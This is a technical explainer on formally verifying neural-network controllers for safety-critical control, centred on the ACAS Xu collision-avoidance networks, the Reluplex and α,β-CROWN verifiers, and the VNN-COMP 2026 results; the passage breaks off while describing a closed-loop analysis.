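# Choosing AI architectures for formal verifiability in safety-critical control

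## What it means to prove a controller safe

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to show that a system meets an exact statement of what it must do. Control systems that contain machine learning are hard to verify because a training procedure produces their decision rule by adjusting thousands or billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right on examples. A designer who wants a proof can choose a smaller or more constrained kind of AI that a computer can analyse completely, and accept the resulting loss of performance. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe this as a compromise, because systems built from explicit rules tend to be more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones tend to scale better.

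Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering. A controller, or policy, is the rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. The plant is the physical system under control, such as an aircraft or a robot arm, or the mathematical model that represents it in a proof. Together, the controller and plant form a closed loop, in which each action changes the plant's state and therefore the controller's next input.

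### A table too large for the aircraft

The most studied learned controller in this field comes from aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and advise a manoeuvre when there is a risk of collision. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, advises climbs and descents, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

The designers of ACAS X treated the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making a series of decisions under uncertainty. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. ACAS Xu is meant to avoid collisions while keeping disruptive alerts rare. Dynamic programming uses this model to compute a score for every action in every state, working backwards from the final outcomes. Each score is the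 action's immediate reward plus the average score of the states that may follow. The scores are computed on the ground and stored in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the current state in the table and picks the action with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, a program pursues the same goal by trial and error. It tries actions, usually in a simulator, records the rewards, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. Many of the learned controllers that engineers now want to verify were produced this way, though the ACAS Xu table was not.

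The table was too large for older aircraft computers. Each state in the table for turn advisories has seven variables: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible actions are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, count 120 million grid points and, with five actions at each, 600 million scores, which fill more than 2 gigabytes. The developers had already reduced the table by a factor of 180 from an original of hundreds of gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers could comfortably hold about 120 megabytes, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*,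 report that the latest variants of one GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory, which is still too little for the table.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing the table with a neural network. This type of network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights, adds the results and a constant to get a sum $z$, and outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs came close to the scores in the table. The network stored about 600,000 numbers instead of 600 million, and the file shrank to 2.4 megabytes.

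Even with a training penalty designed to preserve the table's preferred action, the network matched the table's turn advisories in only 90 to 94% of states. It still did better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, apparently because it smoothed the jumps between grid points. Julian and colleagues nevertheless conceded "significant certification concerns" with neural networks. The version that later became famous splits the task among 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each has six layers of 50 units, small enough for exact analysis to look feasible, and verification researchers adopted the networks as a standard test case.

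The standardised system uses tables. The American standards body RTCA (2020) published the ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, in December 2020, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, announced the matching algorithm description, *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), the same month. GlobalSpec carries the scope text of an ACAS Xu algorithm description, which refers readers elsewhere for how the designers optimised "the lookup tables". The networks compress an early prototype (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*), so a proof about them, or a collision found in them, is not a finding about certified equipment. Many studies rely on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source horizontal and vertical systems that are even further from real equipment. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full state spaces of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu are up to 10,000 times larger.

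### The logical form of a safety claim

Matching a table in 94% of states is a measurement. A proof needs a different sort of claim. Write $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $\pi$ for the controller, and $d_t$ for the disturbance, meaning anything that affects the plant and that the controller does not choose, such as wind or another pilot's turns. The plant model $f$ gives the next state. The safety claim is then

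$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \ \forall d_0, d_1, \ldots \in D,\ \ \forall t \ge 0:\quad x_t \notin U, \qquad \text{where } x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), d_t).$$

Proving a controller safe means proving that, from every starting state in the set $X_0$ and under every sequence of disturbances drawn from the set $D$, the closed loop never enters the unsafe set $U$. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the same form for a plant without disturbances. A single unsafe combination of starting state and disturbances disproves the safety claim, so no number of safe examples is enough to prove it. The three sets and the plant model make up the specification, the exact statement of what must hold and under which conditions.

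A short argument can sometimes prove a controller safe across infinitely many possible futures. For example, suppose a water tank overflows above 60 cm. Once a minute a controller reads the level. At 50 cm or more it opens a drain, which removes 3 cm over the next minute; otherwise it keeps the drain shut. Rain, the disturbance, adds between 0 and 2 cm a minute, and the tank starts somewhere between empty and 40 cm. If the level is between 0 and 52 cm at one reading, it will still be in that range at the next. From below 50 cm it can rise by at most 2 cm, so it stays under 52 cm, and from 50 cm or above it falls by at least 1 cm. Every starting level is in this range and no overflowing level is, so the tank never overflows, whatever the pattern of rain.

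The range from 0 to 52 cm is an invariant set, meaning that the closed loop never leaves it once inside. To prove safety with such a set, it is enough to check that it contains $X_0$, that it does not overlap $U$, and that every allowed single step from inside it ends inside it. By induction, every trajectory that starts in $X_0$ then stays in the set and never reaches $U$. Much of the skill in this field is in finding such sets for plants that are harder to analyze than a tank.

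The other common method uses the reachable set, the set of all states that the closed loop can enter from the starting states. For the tank, it runs from 0 to just short of 52 cm. For a neural network steering an aircraft, the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so a program computes a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set avoids $U$, the proof is complete. If it overlaps $U$, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the real system never enters.

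A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. A verifier that relies on enlarged sets can be sound and still return "unknown" for a safe controller. Exact methods for ReLU networks avoid this, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size. Soundness is essential to a safety argument because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous controller that then goes into service, whereas an incomplete one wastes engineers' time.

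### One decision or the whole flight

Much of the published work on "verified neural networks" proves something weaker than the claim above. It proves open-loop properties, which are conditions on a single input and the controller's output for it. For example, one of the first properties researchers checked on the ACAS Xu networks is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network commands a turn. Bak and Tran point out that proving such properties does not prove the system safe. The proof does not cover how the aircraft responds to the turn, or which advisory comes a second later.

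A controller can satisfy an open-loop property without keeping the system safe. In the tank example, the controller always satisfies the open-loop property "whenever the level is 50 cm or more, the drain opens." If rain adds 4 cm a minute instead of 2, the tank overflows even though the controller still satisfies that property.

Learned policies pose a further problem because the policy itself determines which states come next. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can behave acceptably at each step and still violate safety when small errors compound over a long run. Even so, the field's mature tools are those that analyse single decisions. In the survey's table of formal (as opposed to probabilistic) methods, every entry but one analyses one decision at a time. This makes sense commercially and academically, since an open-loop check needs no plant model, but anyone judging a safety case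 should ask early whether the theorem includes a model of the plant.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Extensive testing is a good alternative to such demanding proof for many products. It is inadequate at the highest safety levels because demonstrating the required failure rates would take too many hours of testing.

The usual safety target comes from aviation. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of systems in transport aeroplanes, defines a failure condition as catastrophic if it would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

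Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), derive this model from a program that receives inputs many times a second and fails on each with the same tiny probability. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. A bound with 95% confidence has a precise meaning, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) spells out for self-driving cars: if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ gives

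$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support a claimed failure rate of one per billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand machines running continuously. A single failure increases the hours required, and a change to the software restarts the count.

Butler and Finelli also considered the obvious workarounds. One is to repair bugs as they are found, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. They tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped below one in a thousand after six repairs. The extrapolated rate reached the target only after 23 repairs, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken hundreds of thousands of years. Another workaround is to run several versions written by separate teams and combine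 their outputs by voting. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, and run once a second, the voted system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything up to about one in a hundred. Experiments had already cast doubt on independence. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted.

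The one exception is a system that makes decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. If it makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, it could reach the target in 16 days of testing. A flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, so this exception helps little here.

Two later developments weaken this conclusion but don't overturn it. The first is a Bayesian approach, in which a tester who already has grounds for confidence needs fewer failure-free hours. A conservative version guards against wishful thinking by using the most pessimistic prior consistent with what the tester is willing to assert. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing of a self-driving car to a feasible amount. But the tester has to justify that confidence, and a proof is one of the better ways to do so.

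The second is fast simulation. Twenty years after their first paper on the problem, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. But we then have to trust the simulator and the program that judges whether each simulated answer was right. Random simulation is also poor at finding rare cases. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that simulations cover only finitely many encounters. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with vertical separation shrinking and saw only a handful of collisions, none with the protected aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. Their exhaustive analysis found a collision at 964 feet per second.

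Regulators do not, however, ask software developers to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours by experiment. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. For design errors it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of stating requirements, checking them and tracing them into the product, and it treats failure-rate figures as a supplement to engineering judgement. Littlewood and Strigini were unconvinced, arguing that good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable result and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps.

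They also argued that proof supports a belief that the system has no faults of a certain kind, which is different from supporting any particular failure rate. They complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false. A proof replaces an impossible amount of testing with a set of assumptions, most of which are in the specification.

### Writing the specification

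Bak and Tran's study of the ACAS Xu networks is a good example to follow because it states each element of its analysis explicitly, so a reader can disagree with any of them.

Proving a controller safe starts with defining the unsafe set. In aircraft collision avoidance, this can be the near mid-air collision, in which horizontal separation is below 500 feet and vertical separation is lost. This definition does not cover needless alerts, so a controller that swerves away from every distant aircraft could satisfy the specification and still be useless. Performance therefore needs its own measure alongside the proof.

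Their plant model assumes that both aircraft hold constant speed and that the protected aircraft turns at exactly 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. These assumptions keep the mathematics tractable, but real aircraft do not fly like that. Farrell and colleagues list modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems. In one of their cases, a robotic arm for capturing space debris, some of the 20 requirements looked satisfactory in simulation until tests on a physical rig exposed the limits of the hardware.

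The choice of disturbances is the part of a specification most likely to make it trivial or impossible to meet. If an intruder is faster than the protected aircraft and may manoeuvre as it likes, it can force a collision whatever the controller does. Bak and Tran went to the other extreme and allowed no disturbance, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight. They defend this as a minimum, since a system ought at least to be safe under ideal conditions. This works well for finding faults, because a system that allows a collision under ideal conditions fails even that minimum, but a proof of safety under the same conditions would leave most of the practical question unanswered. A specification meant to support deployment has to include sensor error, delay and some manoeuvring by the intruder, with limits that can be justified from data.

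A safety proof has to account for timing. The ACAS Xu networks issue an advisory once a second, and Bak and Tran's analysis checks for collisions only at those instants. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the top of the permitted range, close 2,400 feet between checks. The unsafe zone is 1,000 feet across, so one aircraft could pass straight through it undetected. Known methods enlarge the sets to cover the time between checks, but this makes the analysis more pessimistic. Delay can also invalidate a proof. If the reading in the water tank arrives a minute late, the level can climb to almost 54 cm, outside the invariant set that the proof used. The tank is still safe, but showing that requires a new proof.

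The last item is the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which its evidence holds. For the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran took it from the ranges used in training: speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder, at distances up to 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles. Their starting states lie just beyond that distance, so every encounter begins before the networks become active. Narrowing the domain is the easiest way to make a failed proof succeed, and it is sometimes legitimate. But the FAA expects equipment to work across the aeroplane's full normal operating envelope and in any weather the aeroplane is reasonably likely to meet. If the domain is narrower than that, something else has to keep the aircraft inside it or take over when the aircraft leaves.

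### What each design gives up

Some designs constrain the learned part so that a verifier can handle it. With a small neural network, one with hundreds of units instead of millions, a verifier can cover every allowed input, but the designer gives up rich inputs such as camera images and some accuracy. A decision tree reduces the controller to a series of threshold comparisons but is less compact. On the ACAS Xu table, Julian and colleagues found that trees of up to 100 megabytes, forty times the size of the network, still chose the wrong action in more than 6% of states. A controller can also be trained together with a certificate, a function of the state that proves stability or safety if it is shown to satisfy certain inequalities. This works only for plants with a usable model and policies for which training can find such a function.

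Other approaches leave the learned controller unchanged and constrain the actions that reach the plant. A shield, computed from a model and a specification, blocks or replaces unsafe actions, including some that would have turned out well. Marzari and colleagues find that demonstrations so far have mostly involved small problems with discrete states. Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller run until a monitor hands control to a simple verified backup. The monitor has to intervene early enough for the backup to succeed, and each intervention gives up the unverified controller's better performance.

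## Checking a small neural network against a stated property

An open-loop property of a small network, such as one of the 45 for ACAS Xu, has two parts, a condition $P$ on the inputs and a condition $Q$ on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the question for a network $f$ as whether

$$\forall x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

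A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input for which $P$ holds and $Q$ fails. The property is true exactly when no counterexample exists.

For a controller, $P$ is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu set forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an oncoming intruder is directly ahead. For a verifier, this property is written as five input ranges (for the distance, two angles and two speeds) and a condition on the five outputs. Each output is the score for one advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A counterexample is any point in the box where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

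### Two cases for every unit

A ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, either passes $z$ through or outputs zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls it active in the first case and inactive in the second. Once we fix the case of every unit, we can replace each $\max$ with $z$ or zero, and the network becomes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The inputs that put the units in those cases satisfy linear inequalities, $z \ge 0$ for each active unit and $z \le 0$ for each inactive one. Looking for a counterexample among these inputs is a linear program, the problem of finding a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs quickly, even with thousands of variables.

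A network with two units shows the idea:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

To prove that $y$ is at most 1.5, we check the four combinations of active and inactive units. If the first unit is active and the second inactive, then $x \ge 0$ and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If the first is inactive and the second active, then $x \le 0$ and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The units can both be active or both inactive only at $x = 0$, where $y$ is 0. In all four cases $y$ is at most 1, so the property holds.

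A network of $n$ units, each either active or inactive, has $2^n$ combinations of states. For the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Most of these combinations are impossible, but a program has to find out which. Katz and colleagues note that the number of cases overwhelms solvers that enumerate them, in practice as well as in theory. They also note that earlier dedicated tools had verified only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

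They also prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. The argument has two halves. Confirming a counterexample is easy, since it only takes one run of the network. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. A single ReLU can encode a clause. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are each 0 or 1, then

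$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Add up one such unit per clause, include a few more to force the inputs to 0 or 1, and the network reaches its maximum output only if some choice satisfies every clause.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and flight controllers are not trained to encode logic formulas. Even networks that do encode them can be verified at modest sizes. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes 100 such networks, built from formulas with 2 to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all of them. Because the problem is NP-complete, however, no verifier is guaranteed to finish in a practical amount of time, and a designer cannot predict how long a proof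 will take from the network's size alone.

### Reluplex

Reluplex was the first tool to handle networks as large as the ACAS Xu ones, about ten times the size that earlier methods could verify. Its main idea is to put off choosing a unit's case for as long as possible.

It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. At each step, the algorithm moves an out-of-range variable back into range and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. It stops when every variable is in range, which gives a solution, or when no adjustment can bring a variable back into range, which proves that there is no solution.

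Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it. Trial values may temporarily break the rule connecting the two or fall out of range, and the algorithm repairs both kinds of fault in the same way. It splits a unit into two cases only when these repairs fail to settle it. It first assumes that the unit is active, and if this leads to a contradiction, it goes back and assumes that the unit is inactive.

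On the small network above, Reluplex would look for a solution with $y \ge 1.5$. Starting with every variable at zero, it might raise the first unit's output to 1.5. The unit's input no longer matches its output, so the algorithm raises $x$ to 1.5, which is out of range. It moves $x$ back to 1, and now $y$ is too small again. Further repairs repeat this cycle, so the algorithm splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, $x$ is not negative, the second unit must output zero, and $y = x \le 1$. If it is inactive, only the second unit contributes and $y = -x \le 1$. Both branches contradict $y \ge 1.5$, so there is no counterexample. One split settled both units, so the algorithm did not have to consider all four combinations of active and inactive units.

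The same shortcut matters far more with 300 units. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small disturbances to certain inputs do not change the advisory. But Ladner and colleagues report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

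### Bounding the output

A faster approach computes guaranteed bounds on the output instead of solving the problem exactly. The crudest version, interval arithmetic, passes a range through the network one operation at a time. In the small network, $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so each ReLU outputs a value in $[0, 1]$ and their sum lies in $[0, 2]$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because 2 is greater than 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 for the first unit and $-1$ for the second at the same time.

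Splitting the input range in two fixes this. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the second unit's input is never positive, so it outputs zero and $y$ is at most 1. For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$, the first unit outputs zero and $y$ is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues present ReluVal, a verifier built on this principle. They call the error in the first attempt the dependency problem, because interval arithmetic does not track that both units depend on the same input. Besides splitting, ReluVal carries formulas through the network instead of bare numbers. Their example is a toy drone-steering network whose inputs are a distance $a$ between 4 and 6 and an angle $b$ between 1 and 5. Its two hidden units compute $2a + 3b$ and $a + b$, and its output is the first minus the second.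 The property is that the output never exceeds 20. Plain intervals give $[11, 27]$ and $[5, 11]$ for the units and $[0, 22]$ for the output, which is too wide to prove the property. The formula for the output is $a + 2b$, which lies between 6 and 16, so ReluVal proves the property in one pass.

ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. Within four hours on an eight-core machine, it proved one property that Reluplex had left undecided after more than five days.

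Its formulas have a weak spot, though. Both units in the drone example are always active. When a unit might be in either case, ReluVal falls back on plain numbers and loses the connection to the inputs. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, keeps the connection by trapping the ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$, then, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*,

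$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - \ell)}{u - \ell} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

In the small network, $\ell = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. The two units are therefore at most $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$. These bounds add up to 1 because $x$ cancels, which proves the property without splitting.

In a deep network the program works backwards. To find a lower limit on the output, it starts with the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last layer. It replaces each unit with a positive weight by that unit's lower line, and each unit with a negative weight by its upper line. It then substitutes the previous layer's weights, which gives a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. To get the worst case over a box, it sets each input with a positive coefficient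 to its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its highest. The lines require $\ell$ and $u$ for every unit, which the program finds by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that unit. One pass takes about as much computation as one backward pass in ordinary training.

Bounding each unit with a line is sometimes too loose to prove a true property. Suppose we want to prove that $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, which rises to 0.5 and then stays flat, is at most 0.6 on the same range. To bound $y$ from above, we replace the first unit with its upper line, $(x+1)/2$, and the second, which is subtracted, with its lower line, $\alpha(x - 0.5)$. The best choice is $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives a limit of 0.75, too high to prove the property. If we split the range at zero, both units are inactive on the left, so $y$ is 0. On the right, the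 first unit equals $x$, and choosing $\alpha = 1$ gives a limit of $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$, which proves the property.

Branch and bound automates this. The program computes a limit for the whole box, and if the limit is too weak, it cuts the box in two and tries each half. It discards every piece on which the property is proved and keeps cutting the rest. Smaller boxes give tighter limits because the lines fit more closely and more units stay in a single case. To choose which input to cut, Li and colleagues usually multiply the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the current limit. They cut the input with the largest product because that cut is likely to help most. Verifiers can also split on a unit's case, as Reluplex does. The α in the tool's name refers to a search for the best slopes, and the β refers to a method of including these unit splits when computing the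 limits.

The calculations on different pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. In a typical run, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards a violation. If this fails, it computes one set of limits without splitting, then starts branch and bound. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

### Nine years on the same networks

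The ACAS Xu benchmark in VNN-COMP still uses the 45 prototype networks. Its ten properties are all open-loop. Properties 1 and 2 concern a distant intruder that is much slower than the protected aircraft, and Properties 3 and 4 concern an intruder directly ahead. The competition checks these four on every network. Properties 5 to 10 are narrower, and each applies to one network, for a total of 186 instances with a time limit of 116 seconds each.

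In 2026 three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 instances. They proved the property in 139 and found a counterexample in the other 47. α,β-CROWN solved most instances in less than three seconds. It took 12.9 seconds to solve one of the hardest, on which several other tools ran out of time. All three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor, which accounts for some of their speed.

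The 47 counterexamples are less alarming than they look. Judging by the order of the instances in the results, 39 of them violate Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost of the five advisories when the intruder is distant and slow. A violation would most likely cause a needless turn. Researchers also began checking the first four properties on all 45 networks only after the original study, so some counterexamples come from networks that nobody had claimed would satisfy the property.

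SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, solved 92 of this benchmark's 186 instances, so about half of them no longer need advanced methods. It searches for a counterexample, computes limits without any splitting, and stops if neither step settles the matter. For networks of this size and properties of this kind, the effort of verification is now hardly a reason to avoid a neural network.

The overall ranking covers 24 benchmarks, many of them much harder. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum is 2,400. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 places. Only seven tools took part that year.

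| Tool | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | ACAS Xu instances solved, of 186 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 | 186 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2278.6 | 186 | – |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1813.6 | 186 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1725.5 | 183 | 2 |
| NNV | 5 | 1149.5 | 177 | 5 |
| CORA | 6 | 1055.5 | 184 | 4 |
| Bright | 7 | 1000.5 | 179 | – |
| n2v | 8 | 984.5 | 118 | – |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 92 | – |
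| ACT | 10 | 650.3 | 178 | – |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 183 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 450.8 | 157 | 7 |
| Agate | 13 | 0 | 85 | – |

The choice of a tool from a ranking table should depend on how the tool works as well as where it ranked. SobolBox samples the network and then refines the most extreme samples, so its report that a property holds is a well-informed guess, not a proof.

The most surprising entry is Vibecheck, a newcomer that finished second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak (a co-author of the ACAS Xu study described earlier) built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines mostly known techniques, including line-based limits and a fast branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN and well ahead of tools that research groups had developed over several years, and the organisers recorded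 no wrong answers from it on the main benchmarks. If two people can now build a strong verifier in two months, a project can realistically check the same property with several separately written ones. This is a sensible precaution because verifiers sometimes return wrong answers.

### Designing a network that is easy to verify

Designers who know that a network must pass a verifier can make it easier to verify from the start, but each way of doing this has a drawback.

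The most direct is to have fewer units that switch. A unit that stays in one case across the whole input box needs no approximation and no splitting. The drone example was easy for this reason. The number of switching units depends partly on how a network represents its function, and not only on the function itself. If a unit is always active, its output $z$ equals

$$c + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - z)$$

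for any constant $c$. This replaces one settled unit with two that may switch, and changes nothing about what the network computes. A tool called ReluSplitter deliberately destabilises units to make benchmarks harder while keeping the function the same. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances in the ReluSplitter set, which mixes original and altered networks, but PyRAT solved only 94. A designer can work in the opposite direction and remove needless switching. There is a limit to this, because a network in which no unit ever switches is just a linear formula, and a controller that needs to turn left in one situation and right in another has to switch somewhere.

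Training can also encourage tight limits. Ordinary training penalises a network for a wrong output on each example. In interval-bound training, the program draws a small box around the example, computes limits on the output over the whole box, and penalises the worst output that those limits allow. Gradient methods can reduce this penalty because the limits vary smoothly enough with the weights. Even quickly computed limits tend to be tight on the resulting network.

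One objection is that such training usually reduces accuracy. Another is that it helps only with the property the designer trained for, which may differ slightly from the one the verifier later checks. Cordeiro and colleagues point to such mismatches in the literature, even for simple robustness properties. Verification can also still be slow. In tests on image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on up to 14% of the properties for a single network.

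A more radical choice is an architecture with a fast verification method of its own. A two-level lattice network computes

$$y = \max_{j = 1, \ldots, M}\; \min_{i \in S_j}\; (a_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where each $a_i \cdot x + b_i$ is a linear function of the inputs and each $S_j$ is a chosen group of those functions. To prove that $y$ never exceeds some limit, it is enough to show for each group that its functions cannot all exceed the limit at the same input. That takes one linear program per group, so $M$ in total, and the exponential number of cases never arises. Lower limits are harder, because a violation has to occur in every group at once and the program must work out which function is responsible in each.

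The designer of a lattice network has to decide in advance how many linear functions and groups to allow, and imitating an ordinary network may take a very large number of them. The lattice networks in VNN-COMP are randomly generated and have only two inputs and one output, so they provide little evidence about real controllers. General-purpose tools, including α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, now solve all 32 of those instances, which weakens the case for adopting an unusual architecture on a small problem. Some of these networks have tens of millions of weights once converted to a standard format, but most of the weights are zero, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

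Width is a better guide, though not a reliable one. Each extra unit adds a possible split and another place where the lines fit loosely. The image-classifier tests included a normal and a widened version of each network. For small disturbances of the image, widening raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of properties on which the verifier ran out of time from 6.6% to 14.3%. For larger disturbances, the widened network timed out no more often than the normal one. A narrow network is more likely to be provable, but it has less capacity to follow a complicated table of advisories, so the designer has to measure how much it gets wrong.

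Having few inputs probably did the most to make ACAS Xu easier to verify. Dividing each of its five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a graphics processor can check quickly. Doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image gives $10^{3072}$ boxes, so a verifier for an image network has to branch on units instead, and such a network has far more units than ACAS Xu. The drawback of having few inputs is that the controller works only from what other equipment has already measured and summarised.

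Five inputs are enough only because the designers split the task among 45 networks, which makes each proof easier but leaves gaps between the proofs. Until 2026, the standard format for stating properties could refer to only one network at a time, so it could not express a requirement that neighbouring networks agree. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express this, but the requirement is still open-loop.

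## Whether the ACAS Xu networks keep aircraft apart

Julian and Kochenderfer describe the open-loop ACAS Xu properties as sanity checks. In one collision described below, each advisory looks sensible on its own, but the controller orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and keeps ordering turns until the aircraft collide.

A closed-loop proof also has to cover switching between networks, since one flight can use many of the 45. Bak and Tran set out to prove that no collision is possible anywhere in the networks' operating range, assuming, as before, perfect sensing, instant compliance with advisories, constant speeds and an intruder flying straight.

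### Working backwards from a collision

Their method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. On a 500-foot grid, for example, every intruder position within a 500-foot square becomes the centre of that square. For a given rounded heading and pair of speeds, the network therefore gives only one advisory for the whole square. A program can find that advisory by running the network once, without analysing the inside of the network.

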